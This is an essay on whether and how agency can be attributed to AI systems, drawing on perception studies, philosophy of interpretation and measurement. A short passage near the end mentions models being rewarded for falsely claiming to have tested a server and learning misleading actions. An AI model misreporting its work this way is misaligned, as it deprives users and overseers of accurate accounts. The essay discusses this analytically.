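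There is good evidence that people see agents where there are none, since 33 of 34 viewers saw them in cardboard shapes. The evidence that people recognise agents with a single mechanism is weaker. Beier and Carey (2013) concluded that infants use one mechanism when something responds to them directly and a different, context-sensitive one when they watch it respond to somebody else. Using other cues, such as efficiency, requires further calculations.

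The findings on development also fit poorly with a mechanism that detects agents from very little evidence, even in early infancy. Biro and colleagues report that older infants attributed a goal to a wooden rod if it moved by itself and had a noticeable effect on its target. The youngest, at about six months, did so only if the rod also reached the target in several different ways. If the mechanism were as sensitive in early infancy as in adulthood, we would not expect the youngest infants to need more evidence than older ones.

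Heider and Simmel's film does not show that people are biased towards seeing agents. To measure a bias, an experimenter has to mix scenes that contain agents with scenes that don't, then count how often people miss agents and how often they see agents that aren't there. The film had no agents for anyone to miss. People do tend to see agents in simple movements, but this tendency could come from several systems that develop at different ages rather than from a single mechanism for detecting agents.

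### How people see chatbots

A chatbot does not move, but it responds to almost everything its user writes, and this contingency is a strong cue of agency. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) lists other features that lead users to perceive agency, including matching the user's slang, referring to past conversations and using phrases such as "I think". Developers can add or remove many of these features without changing what the system can do outside the conversation. A coding assistant that repairs servers overnight and leaves no messages gives few of these cues, although it changes much more outside the conversation than a chatbot that only talks.

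People respond to these cues differently. Timaite and Castelle describe an experiment with ChatGPT from Anicker and Flaßhoff's *Common-sense attributions of AI agency* (2024). In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants described the chatbot as having an agentic quality and others did not. Timaite and Castelle point out that people who share a language and a culture can still disagree about this.

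Language can also show whom people treat as agents. Timaite and Castelle explain that Samoan grammar can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". Anthropologists can use such markers to study how people attribute agency in ordinary speech. English speakers can more easily leave open whether an agent was involved by saying that a file "changed".

In a longer study of chatbot users, Yun and colleagues built a companion chatbot called Day, and 22 adults talked to it for a month, for about 75 hours in total across some 192 sessions. For each conversation, the researchers gave Day a strategy and a goal that the participants did not know about. They interviewed the participants afterwards and gradually revealed Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of them.

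One participant said of the chatbot Day, "It has a mind of its own." When Day kept asking about the same subject, participants perceived more intention in it and sometimes felt pushed. When it announced that it was bored and changed the subject, they felt it was deliberately taking over. Yun and colleagues concluded that the person and the chatbot negotiate control of a conversation turn by turn.

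Participants who suspected an agenda were partly right, because Day had instructions to steer the conversation. But the researchers had written those instructions, so their being right does not show that the goal was Day's own. Learning about the instructions in the interviews changed some participants' attitudes, although Day's past behaviour was the same. Some felt more in control, while others were disappointed. The disappointed participants may have been reacting sensibly to new evidence about where Day's goals came from.

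Someone's view of a chatbot can also be inconsistent. *Tool, Assistant, or Partner?*, a qualitative study of the roles users give ChatGPT, finds contradictions in whether they treat it as human-like. A single questionnaire answer would not show these contradictions.

Interviews with 22 people cannot show how common any of these views is. Yun and colleagues cite a much broader survey from 2023, which found that one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. But sentience is the ability to feel, so the one in five would not include someone who thinks a coding assistant acts without feeling.

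All these studies measure attribution, which is what people take a system to be. Yun and colleagues set aside whether a chatbot has a mind. Whether observers agree would not settle whether a system is an agent. Viewers almost unanimously saw agency in triangles that were not agents, and when users disagree about a chatbot, some may be noticing features that others miss.

Researchers could test whether people's judgements of agency track agency itself by varying how a system behaves separately from how it talks. They could build two coding assistants, one that tries another method when its edits stop working and one that repeats the same edit, and make a chatty and a terse version of each. If users attributed more agency to the chatty versions whether or not they adapted, their judgements would depend mainly on how the assistants talk. If users attributed more agency to the adaptive versions,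 chatty or terse, they would be recognising adaptation, which definitions of agency also require.

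## Whether attributing agency is circular

Comparing users' judgements with a definition of agency is informative only if the definition is based on more than those judgements. People who suspect that it isn't may be objecting to how philosophers define "agent", to the need for an observer who attributes agency, to how researchers check their measures, or to what networks learn from. These are separate objections, and one could be right even if the others are wrong.

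### Agents and actions

Defining an agent as whatever performs actions, and an action as whatever an agent does, is circular. Someone who understood neither word could not use these definitions to tell a bird flapping its wings from a wall falling over. The minimal definition of agency has this problem, and so does the textbook definition of agents as things that perform actions and use feedback.

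Two words can depend on each other without causing trouble. A dictionary may define "buy" and "sell" by each other, but we can still find out whether someone bought a car by checking whether money and the car changed hands. In *Truth, Meaning, and Circularity*, Horisk draws a related distinction between two kinds of circle alleged in a debate about truth and meaning. The first is in the order in which people come to know things, and she finds no such circle. The second is in how we explain the concepts, and she thinks this one is real but acceptable. A circle between "agent" and "action" would also be acceptable if the stricter conditions gave us something to check without already knowing what an agent is.

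Several definitions of agency use terms that seem to presuppose an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent's norms be its own, which sounds circular because it seems that only an agent could own a norm. But their full definition replaces this phrase with processes that enable one another and would run down in isolation, which a biologist can test for without first identifying an agent. Kenton and colleagues speak of decisions and utilities, but their algorithm starts from experiments on variables and adds those labels at the end.

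*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a checkable condition of this kind. To have agency, a system must irreversibly transform the information it receives and be able to adapt that transformation over time. Addition is irreversible because someone who knows only that the total is 7 can't tell whether the numbers were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5. A pocket calculator fails the condition because it always adds in the same way. The paper also considers how far a system's processing depends on "its own prior states and outputs", where "own" means only that they belong to the system under study. The paper offers the condition as necessary and perhaps not sufficient, so a system that meets it may not be an agent.

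Other conditions are less clear. López-Díaz and Gershenson define agency partly by anticipation. If anticipating something means expecting it, we need a separate test for expectations. We could avoid this by requiring only an internal change that happens before an event and would stop happening if the event no longer followed. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* requires that a system itself determine its goals or norms. An internal cause isn't enough for this, since a Parkinson's tremor also starts inside the person. If "itself" means that the person, and not merely some process in her body, determines the goal, the definition relies on the idea of an actor that it was meant to explain. The charge of circularity is therefore fair against any condition that uses "itself" or "own" without a way to check whether the word applies.

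### An abstraction for whom?

*What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a question on LessWrong, asks how agents fit into a world that consists only of physical things. The questioner had no difficulty with rocks, which we can break down into smaller parts, or with the *Odyssey*, which also requires some account of how brains work. An agent seems to be an abstraction too, but agents are what use abstractions. "An abstraction for whom?" the questioner wrote. Hammers don't raise this problem so directly, because the somebody who has to recognise a piece of wood and metal as a hammer is not part of the hammer. We can therefore define hammers now and agents later, but we can't define agents without explaining who does the recognising.

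Only an agent can define agents, but that doesn't mean the definition has to mention the person who wrote it. Opticians use their eyes to examine eyes, but their account of how a lens bends light does not assume that anybody is looking. Similarly, a bacterium can satisfy the three conditions proposed in 2009 without using any abstractions.

The replies on the forum differ in how much they rely on an observer. One commenter took Dennett's view that there is no fact about whether something is an agent, only about whether treating it as one helps to predict what it does. For example, we can predict many of a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, although its calculations have almost nothing in common with human thought. This view still relies on an observer, because the prediction has to be useful to someone.

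Another commenter proposed two tests that do not depend on an observer's opinion. Under the first, a system is goal-driven if it would have acted differently in other circumstances to reach the same goal. Under the second, it has a utility function if changing some part of it makes it pursue a different goal. In the file case, we could make the file read-only to see whether the assistant finds a way round, and replace 9090 with 7070 in the request to see whether its goal changes. These tests avoid circularity, but they set a very low standard. A thermostat also passes both, since it runs the heating for longer when someone opens a window and maintains a different temperature when someone turns the dial.

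A commenter on the forum also suggested that an agent is something more optimised for a task than any simple mechanism one can imagine. An amateur can tell that Garry Kasparov is great at chess because the amateur's own plans usually turn out worse than his. That judgement depends on what the amateur can imagine, so the commenter suggested comparing Kasparov with the simplest program that plays as well. Levin complexity, for example, measures simplicity by a program's length and running time, and two people who use it should get the same answer.

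One commenter, drawing on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason about the world it is part of, accepts that agency comes first. The commenter argues that before we can do physics, we need to know what a theory of physics is and how to tell true theories from false ones. Infra-Bayesian physicalism treats theories as hypotheses, which always belong to someone, so it starts with a "viewpoint agent" who forms hypotheses and makes decisions. Other agents are programs that the universe runs and that score highly on a certain measure. Which programs the universe is running depends on the viewpoint agent's beliefs, although the commenter expects that different agents in the same universe could agree about it.

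Attributing agency this way is circular if we want to explain agency without assuming any agent. The circularity matters much less to someone who wants to know whether a particular network is an agent. The programmer who asks is the viewpoint agent, and the network may or may not be one of the high-scoring programs.

### Interpreters who need interpreters

Philosophers have raised a more exact version of the problem for interpretivism, the view that having a belief or desire is a matter of being best interpreted as having it. Kriegel (2010), in *Interpretation*, argues that this view leads to a regress or a circle. To illustrate this kind of argument, suppose Ann believes that it is raining only because Ben interprets her as believing it. Ben's interpretation is itself a belief, so he has it only because Carol interprets him as having it. The chain either never ends or comes back to someone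 whose beliefs we were trying to explain.

The same argument applies to agency, because taking the intentional stance towards a network is something an agent does. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* quotes the philosopher Williams's warning that Dennett's view, taken as a theory of what beliefs are, would create "a morass of circularities". The paper treats the circularity as acceptable. It argues that an ideal interpreter must be sensitive to truth as well as to the properties that the natural sciences study. This claim is about how to work out what someone thinks, and the paper denies that the interpreter's point of view helps to make it true that they think it.

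Byrne's *Interpretivism* examines the claim that someone has a belief if and only if an ideal, well-informed interpreter would judge that they have it. Byrne doubts that this claim could explain what beliefs consist of, because the interpreter's judgement is also a belief. The claim might still be true, so he also looks for counterexamples. In one, a walker notices a rabbit in tall grass, gives no sign of it and soon forgets. She believed there was a rabbit ahead, and this belief might have affected what she said if she had met a hunter a moment later. But an interpreter who knew only what she actually did could not tell that she had seen it. If Byrne is right, some facts about minds do not depend on an observer's verdict.

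Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, replies that beliefs depend on an interpreter's model of what believers are like, not on the interpreter's judgements. In one example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his boss, Nadia, and she concludes that he thinks eating meat is wrong. In her model, someone with that belief is sincere and refuses meat even when alone. George doesn't fit the model, so he lacks the belief, and Nadia is wrong by her own standard.

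This explains how interpreters can make mistakes, but Curry still requires that somebody actually have such a model. Having one looks like a mental state, so the regress could start again. Curry's answer to a different objection suggests a way to stop it. Some philosophers object that humans must have had beliefs before they could interpret one another. Curry finds it imaginable that the earliest humans had only dispositions to behave in certain ways, and that some of these became beliefs once people began to interpret each other. If having a model is also a set of dispositions, the first interpreter did not need another interpreter.

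### Patterns that nobody has noticed

Dennett's own account requires even less of the interpreter. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) describes a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form black bars, and random noise then changes some of the dots. Someone who wants to send the picture can list every dot, which takes 900 bits, or describe the bars and list the exceptions. As with the glider in the Game of Life, the pattern is real because a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

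Suppose the noise changes each dot with probability p. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about

```
900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits
```

That is about 258 bits when p is 5% and 730 when it is 25%. When p is 50% it is the full 900, so describing the bars saves nothing and the pattern is gone. These numbers are the same whether or not anyone has noticed the bars. A short description can exist before anyone thinks of it, so a pattern in a network's behaviour does not depend on an interpreter who would in turn need another. Dennett says that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers", because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised, but this requires only a possible observer.

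One system can also have more than one real pattern. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones both predict what Ella will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her. They mostly agree but sometimes make different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Both do much better than chance, and each treats his own mistakes as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thought the comparison flawed because Brown and Jones can disagree about what will happen, not just about how to describe it.

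Even if a belief exists only relative to an interpreter, it isn't necessarily a matter of opinion. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore discuss the view that when Smith says "John believes that it's raining", he means that John is in a state that would normally cause Smith to say that it's raining. On this view, believing is a relation between a creature, its mental state, what it believes and an interpreter, but there is still a fact about whether John is in such a state.

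Fodor and Lepore also reject the view because what someone can believe shouldn't depend on what an interpreter can say. In their example, a three-year-old hears his father talk about philosophy and thinks that his father has beliefs that he, the child, could not express. This thought seems true, but the view implies that it contradicts itself. By the same reasoning, a network could have a goal that its observers have no words for.

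### Whether a computed score ends the regress

A program can do part of the interpreter's job. For example, it can score a candidate goal against chance using only arithmetic with probabilities. It doesn't need beliefs about the system it measures, so nobody has to interpret the program for the score to exist. This ends the regress, but somebody still has to choose which goals and beliefs the program considers.

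*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a check that does not depend on how well a stance predicts. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker sees only part of the situation and tries to get as much reward as possible. A system passes if we can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the hidden part, those beliefs change as probability theory requires, and each action is the best one given the beliefs and the goal. The hidden part in this interpretation need only exist mathematically.

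We can try this on the one-rule program, which repeats its last choice after a reward and switches after a miss. Suppose that a prize is always on the left or the right and changes sides between rounds 10% of the time. Each result reveals where the prize has just been, so we can read the program's readiness to go to a side as 90% confidence that the prize is now there. On this reading, the program updates its beliefs correctly and always makes the choice most likely to get the prize, so it passes.

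But it also passes if we assume it wants to avoid the prize and believes the prize changes sides 90% of the time.

| Goal we attribute | Belief we attribute | After finding the prize on the left | After a miss on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the prize | The prize usually stays where it is | Goes left again | Goes right |
| Avoid the prize | The prize usually changes sides | Goes left again | Goes right |

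The two interpretations give the program opposite goals, but any record of its choices would fit both. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) accepts that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and that we don't have to use any of them. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system can be interpreted as having states that combine something like beliefs with something like desires, though the interpretation may be trivial. Since even a rock has such an interpretation, having one doesn't show that a system is an agent.

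If the prize in fact usually stays where it is, we can reject the second interpretation by preferring interpretations in which most of the system's beliefs are true. Fodor and Lepore identify this as one of Dennett's principles. A program could apply it automatically, although people would have decided to include it. Their decision affects the result, but it doesn't require them to assume that the system has any goal.

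### Thermometers and measures of agency

Researchers also expect a measure of agency to match some judgments they already hold. They would probably discard one that classified rocks as agents and people as devices. But if they keep only the measures that match their judgments, the match might seem to prove nothing.

Thermometers once had the same problem. Their first users had little besides their own sense of warmth to show that the rising liquid had anything to do with heat. Later, people used thermometers to correct that sense. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. We trust the thermometer's single reading over both hands.

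On The HPS Podcast, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang discusses this kind of progress as "epistemic iteration", in which people start an inquiry from an imperfect position and use the results to correct it. Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) examines how scientists tested the reliability of thermometers without circularly relying on the thermometers themselves. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes the book as a history of the hidden work needed before "how hot" could have a number.

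Some checks don't require knowing the true temperature. For example, if two thermometers of the same design give different readings in the same bath, at least one of them is wrong. Theory can also reduce dependence on particular instruments. Lecture notes from NYU describe how the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, looked for a concept of temperature that did not depend on any physical thermometer's scale. He drew on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines.

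People don't yet seem to trust any measure of agency enough to give up a firm judgment because of it. Kenton and colleagues rejected their algorithm's result for the human and the robot because they already regarded them as two agents. They were probably right, but they used their judgment to correct the algorithm. They did accept the surprising result that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, but few people had a firm opinion about that beforehand. People also don't need a measure of agency to know that Heider and Simmel's viewers were wrong to see the triangles as agents.

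A measure could earn this kind of trust through its predictions. Suppose an assistant repairs servers overnight without leaving messages, and its users regard it as a simple script. A goal score suggests that it is working to keep the servers reachable. If the assistant then gets round an obstacle nobody foresaw, the users have a reason to change their minds that doesn't depend on whether the score matched their earlier judgements. López-Díaz and Gershenson mean something like this when they say their theory turns agency into a falsifiable research programme.

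A test for self-maintenance and a test for adaptation both count a person as an agent and a rock as a non-agent, but they can give different results for a model with a harness. Applying them to more people and rocks won't settle which test to use for the model. Scientists had a similar difficulty measuring extreme cold, because a mercury thermometer is no use once the mercury has frozen. Extending a measure to new cases is difficult, but it isn't circular here, because assuming that people are agents and rocks are not doesn't assume anything about networks.

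### Networks that learn from people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people often write that they have decided something or will try another way. A model trained on this text will produce similar sentences whether or not anything in it decides or tries.

Bayes' rule shows how much this weakens the evidence:

```
odds after = odds before × P(sentence | agent) / P(sentence | not an agent)
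```

Suppose 90% of agents in a certain situation would write "I'll try another way". If only 1% of systems that are not agents would write it, reading the sentence multiplies the odds of agency by 90. If training has made 90% of those systems write it too, reading it leaves the odds unchanged.

This is a strong objection to relying on what models say about themselves, but it doesn't show that attributing agency to them is circular. If a shop puts a "fresh today" sticker on every loaf, the stickers are useless as evidence of freshness, but no circular reasoning is involved. Customers can still judge the bread by tasting it, and agency can likewise be judged by evidence other than self-reports.

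We can also look at what a system does besides what it says. A system adapts when it tries another method because the first has stopped working, and saying "I'll try another way" is only a sign of this. Suppose an assistant trying to change a server's port discovers that a start-up script overrides the settings file, and then changes the script. It may have learned to do this from human writing, but the server now uses another port, so the assistant has done more than imitate someone solving the problem.

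Besides varying the cases, testers should check the server themselves. Raters who can't see the server may reward a model as much for falsely saying it tested the server as for actually testing it. Training can also produce misleading actions, and a model's collecting useless keys in the mazes may be an example.

Under some definitions of agency, even a successful repair is only a sign of agency. If agency requires consciousness or self-maintenance, a network might do everything a human agent does and still not be an agent. Byrne discusses a case from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a computer on Mars controls a human body that has no brain. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical human would do given any history and present stimulus, so the body behaves exactly as a human being would. Peacocke concludes that the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne considers that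 debatable, and thinks our opinion of the body's mental life should not change if the computer were small enough to fit inside it. A language model doesn't store such a list, but people who agree about everything it does could still disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Why relative does not mean circular

Abel and colleagues agree that observers make choices before they attribute agency, but they do not conclude that the attribution is circular. They argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a frame, which an observer sets by choosing a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful, and the kinds of change that count as adaptation.

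The screen image in Jiang's Atari example and the thermometer's blueprint show the effects of the first two choices. An observer also needs a principle to exclude goals that fit too closely, such as following the exact path a rock took. Abel and colleagues add that one could even say a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what kind of change counts. A policy that turns left at a wall and otherwise goes straight is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself must change, because it always does the same thing in the same place. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

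Velocity is relative too. If a passenger walks at 1 metre per second towards the front of a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Her velocity is undefined until someone chooses a frame of reference. But we can choose the track as the frame without knowing how fast she is walking, so defining her velocity this way isn't circular.

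Before testing an AI assistant for agency, an engineer can decide to treat the harness as part of the system and to count behavior as adaptation only when it responds to changes in the effects of the system's actions. The result depends on these choices, but they do not determine it, because the assistant may still pass or fail. The test would be circular if she counted only agents' goals as meaningful, or if she kept changing the system's boundary until she got the answer she wanted.

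Agency differs from velocity in one important way. Everyone can convert a velocity from one frame to another:

```
velocity relative to the track = velocity relative to the train + velocity of the train
```

Nobody has a similar rule for agency. If the model with its harness passes a test and the model alone fails, no formula derives one result from the other. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical, and they do not define frames mathematically or prove that agency depends on them. They say it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible basis. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* similarly holds that, for a given observer, how well the stance models a system's behaviour is an objective fact.

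They also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling them relative. Physics allows either the track or a moving train as the reference for a railway timetable, but the track is the better choice. Similarly, an engineer who wants to prevent bad edits has good reason to include the harness, while a researcher studying what training did to the weights has good reason to leave it out.

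Attributing agency requires a frame, but sensible frames can still give the same answer. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that any policy counts as adaptive under one choice of frame and as not adaptive under another, but some of these choices are perverse. We could define adaptation so that a driver who takes another road when the usual one is closed has not adapted, but it is hard to think of a purpose this would serve. People may count as agents in every frame that anyone would seriously use. For current networks, reasonable frames do give different answers, as the example of the model with and without its harness shows.

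### Which claims the complaints affect

One premise of the argument from circularity is that human recognition is the only test of agency. This is false if some tests give results that don't depend on anyone recognising an agent. For example, an engineer can change what an edit does and record whether the assistant changes its method. She chooses this test partly because she thinks people are agents and rocks are not, but she doesn't have to assume anything about the assistant. The premise that an attribution can't support itself is correct, and it counts against anyone who says that a network must be an agent because it so obviously acts.

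| Complaint | Claim it counts against | Claim it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| "Agent" and "action" define each other | The minimal definition can tell us whether a network is an agent | The system changes what it does when its actions have different effects |
| Somebody has to do the interpreting | Having a belief or goal consists only in somebody's interpretation | Attributing a certain goal gives a short description of the behaviour |
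| Measures copy our verdicts | A measure is right about networks because it is right about people and rocks | The measure predicts what the system does in new situations |
| Networks copy human signs of agency | A network is an agent because it talks like one | The network got round an obstacle it had not met before |

Someone could accept every claim in the last column and still refuse to call the system an agent, but they would need to name a condition it fails, such as self-maintenance, and argue that agency requires it. Objecting that attributions of agency are circular would not establish either point.
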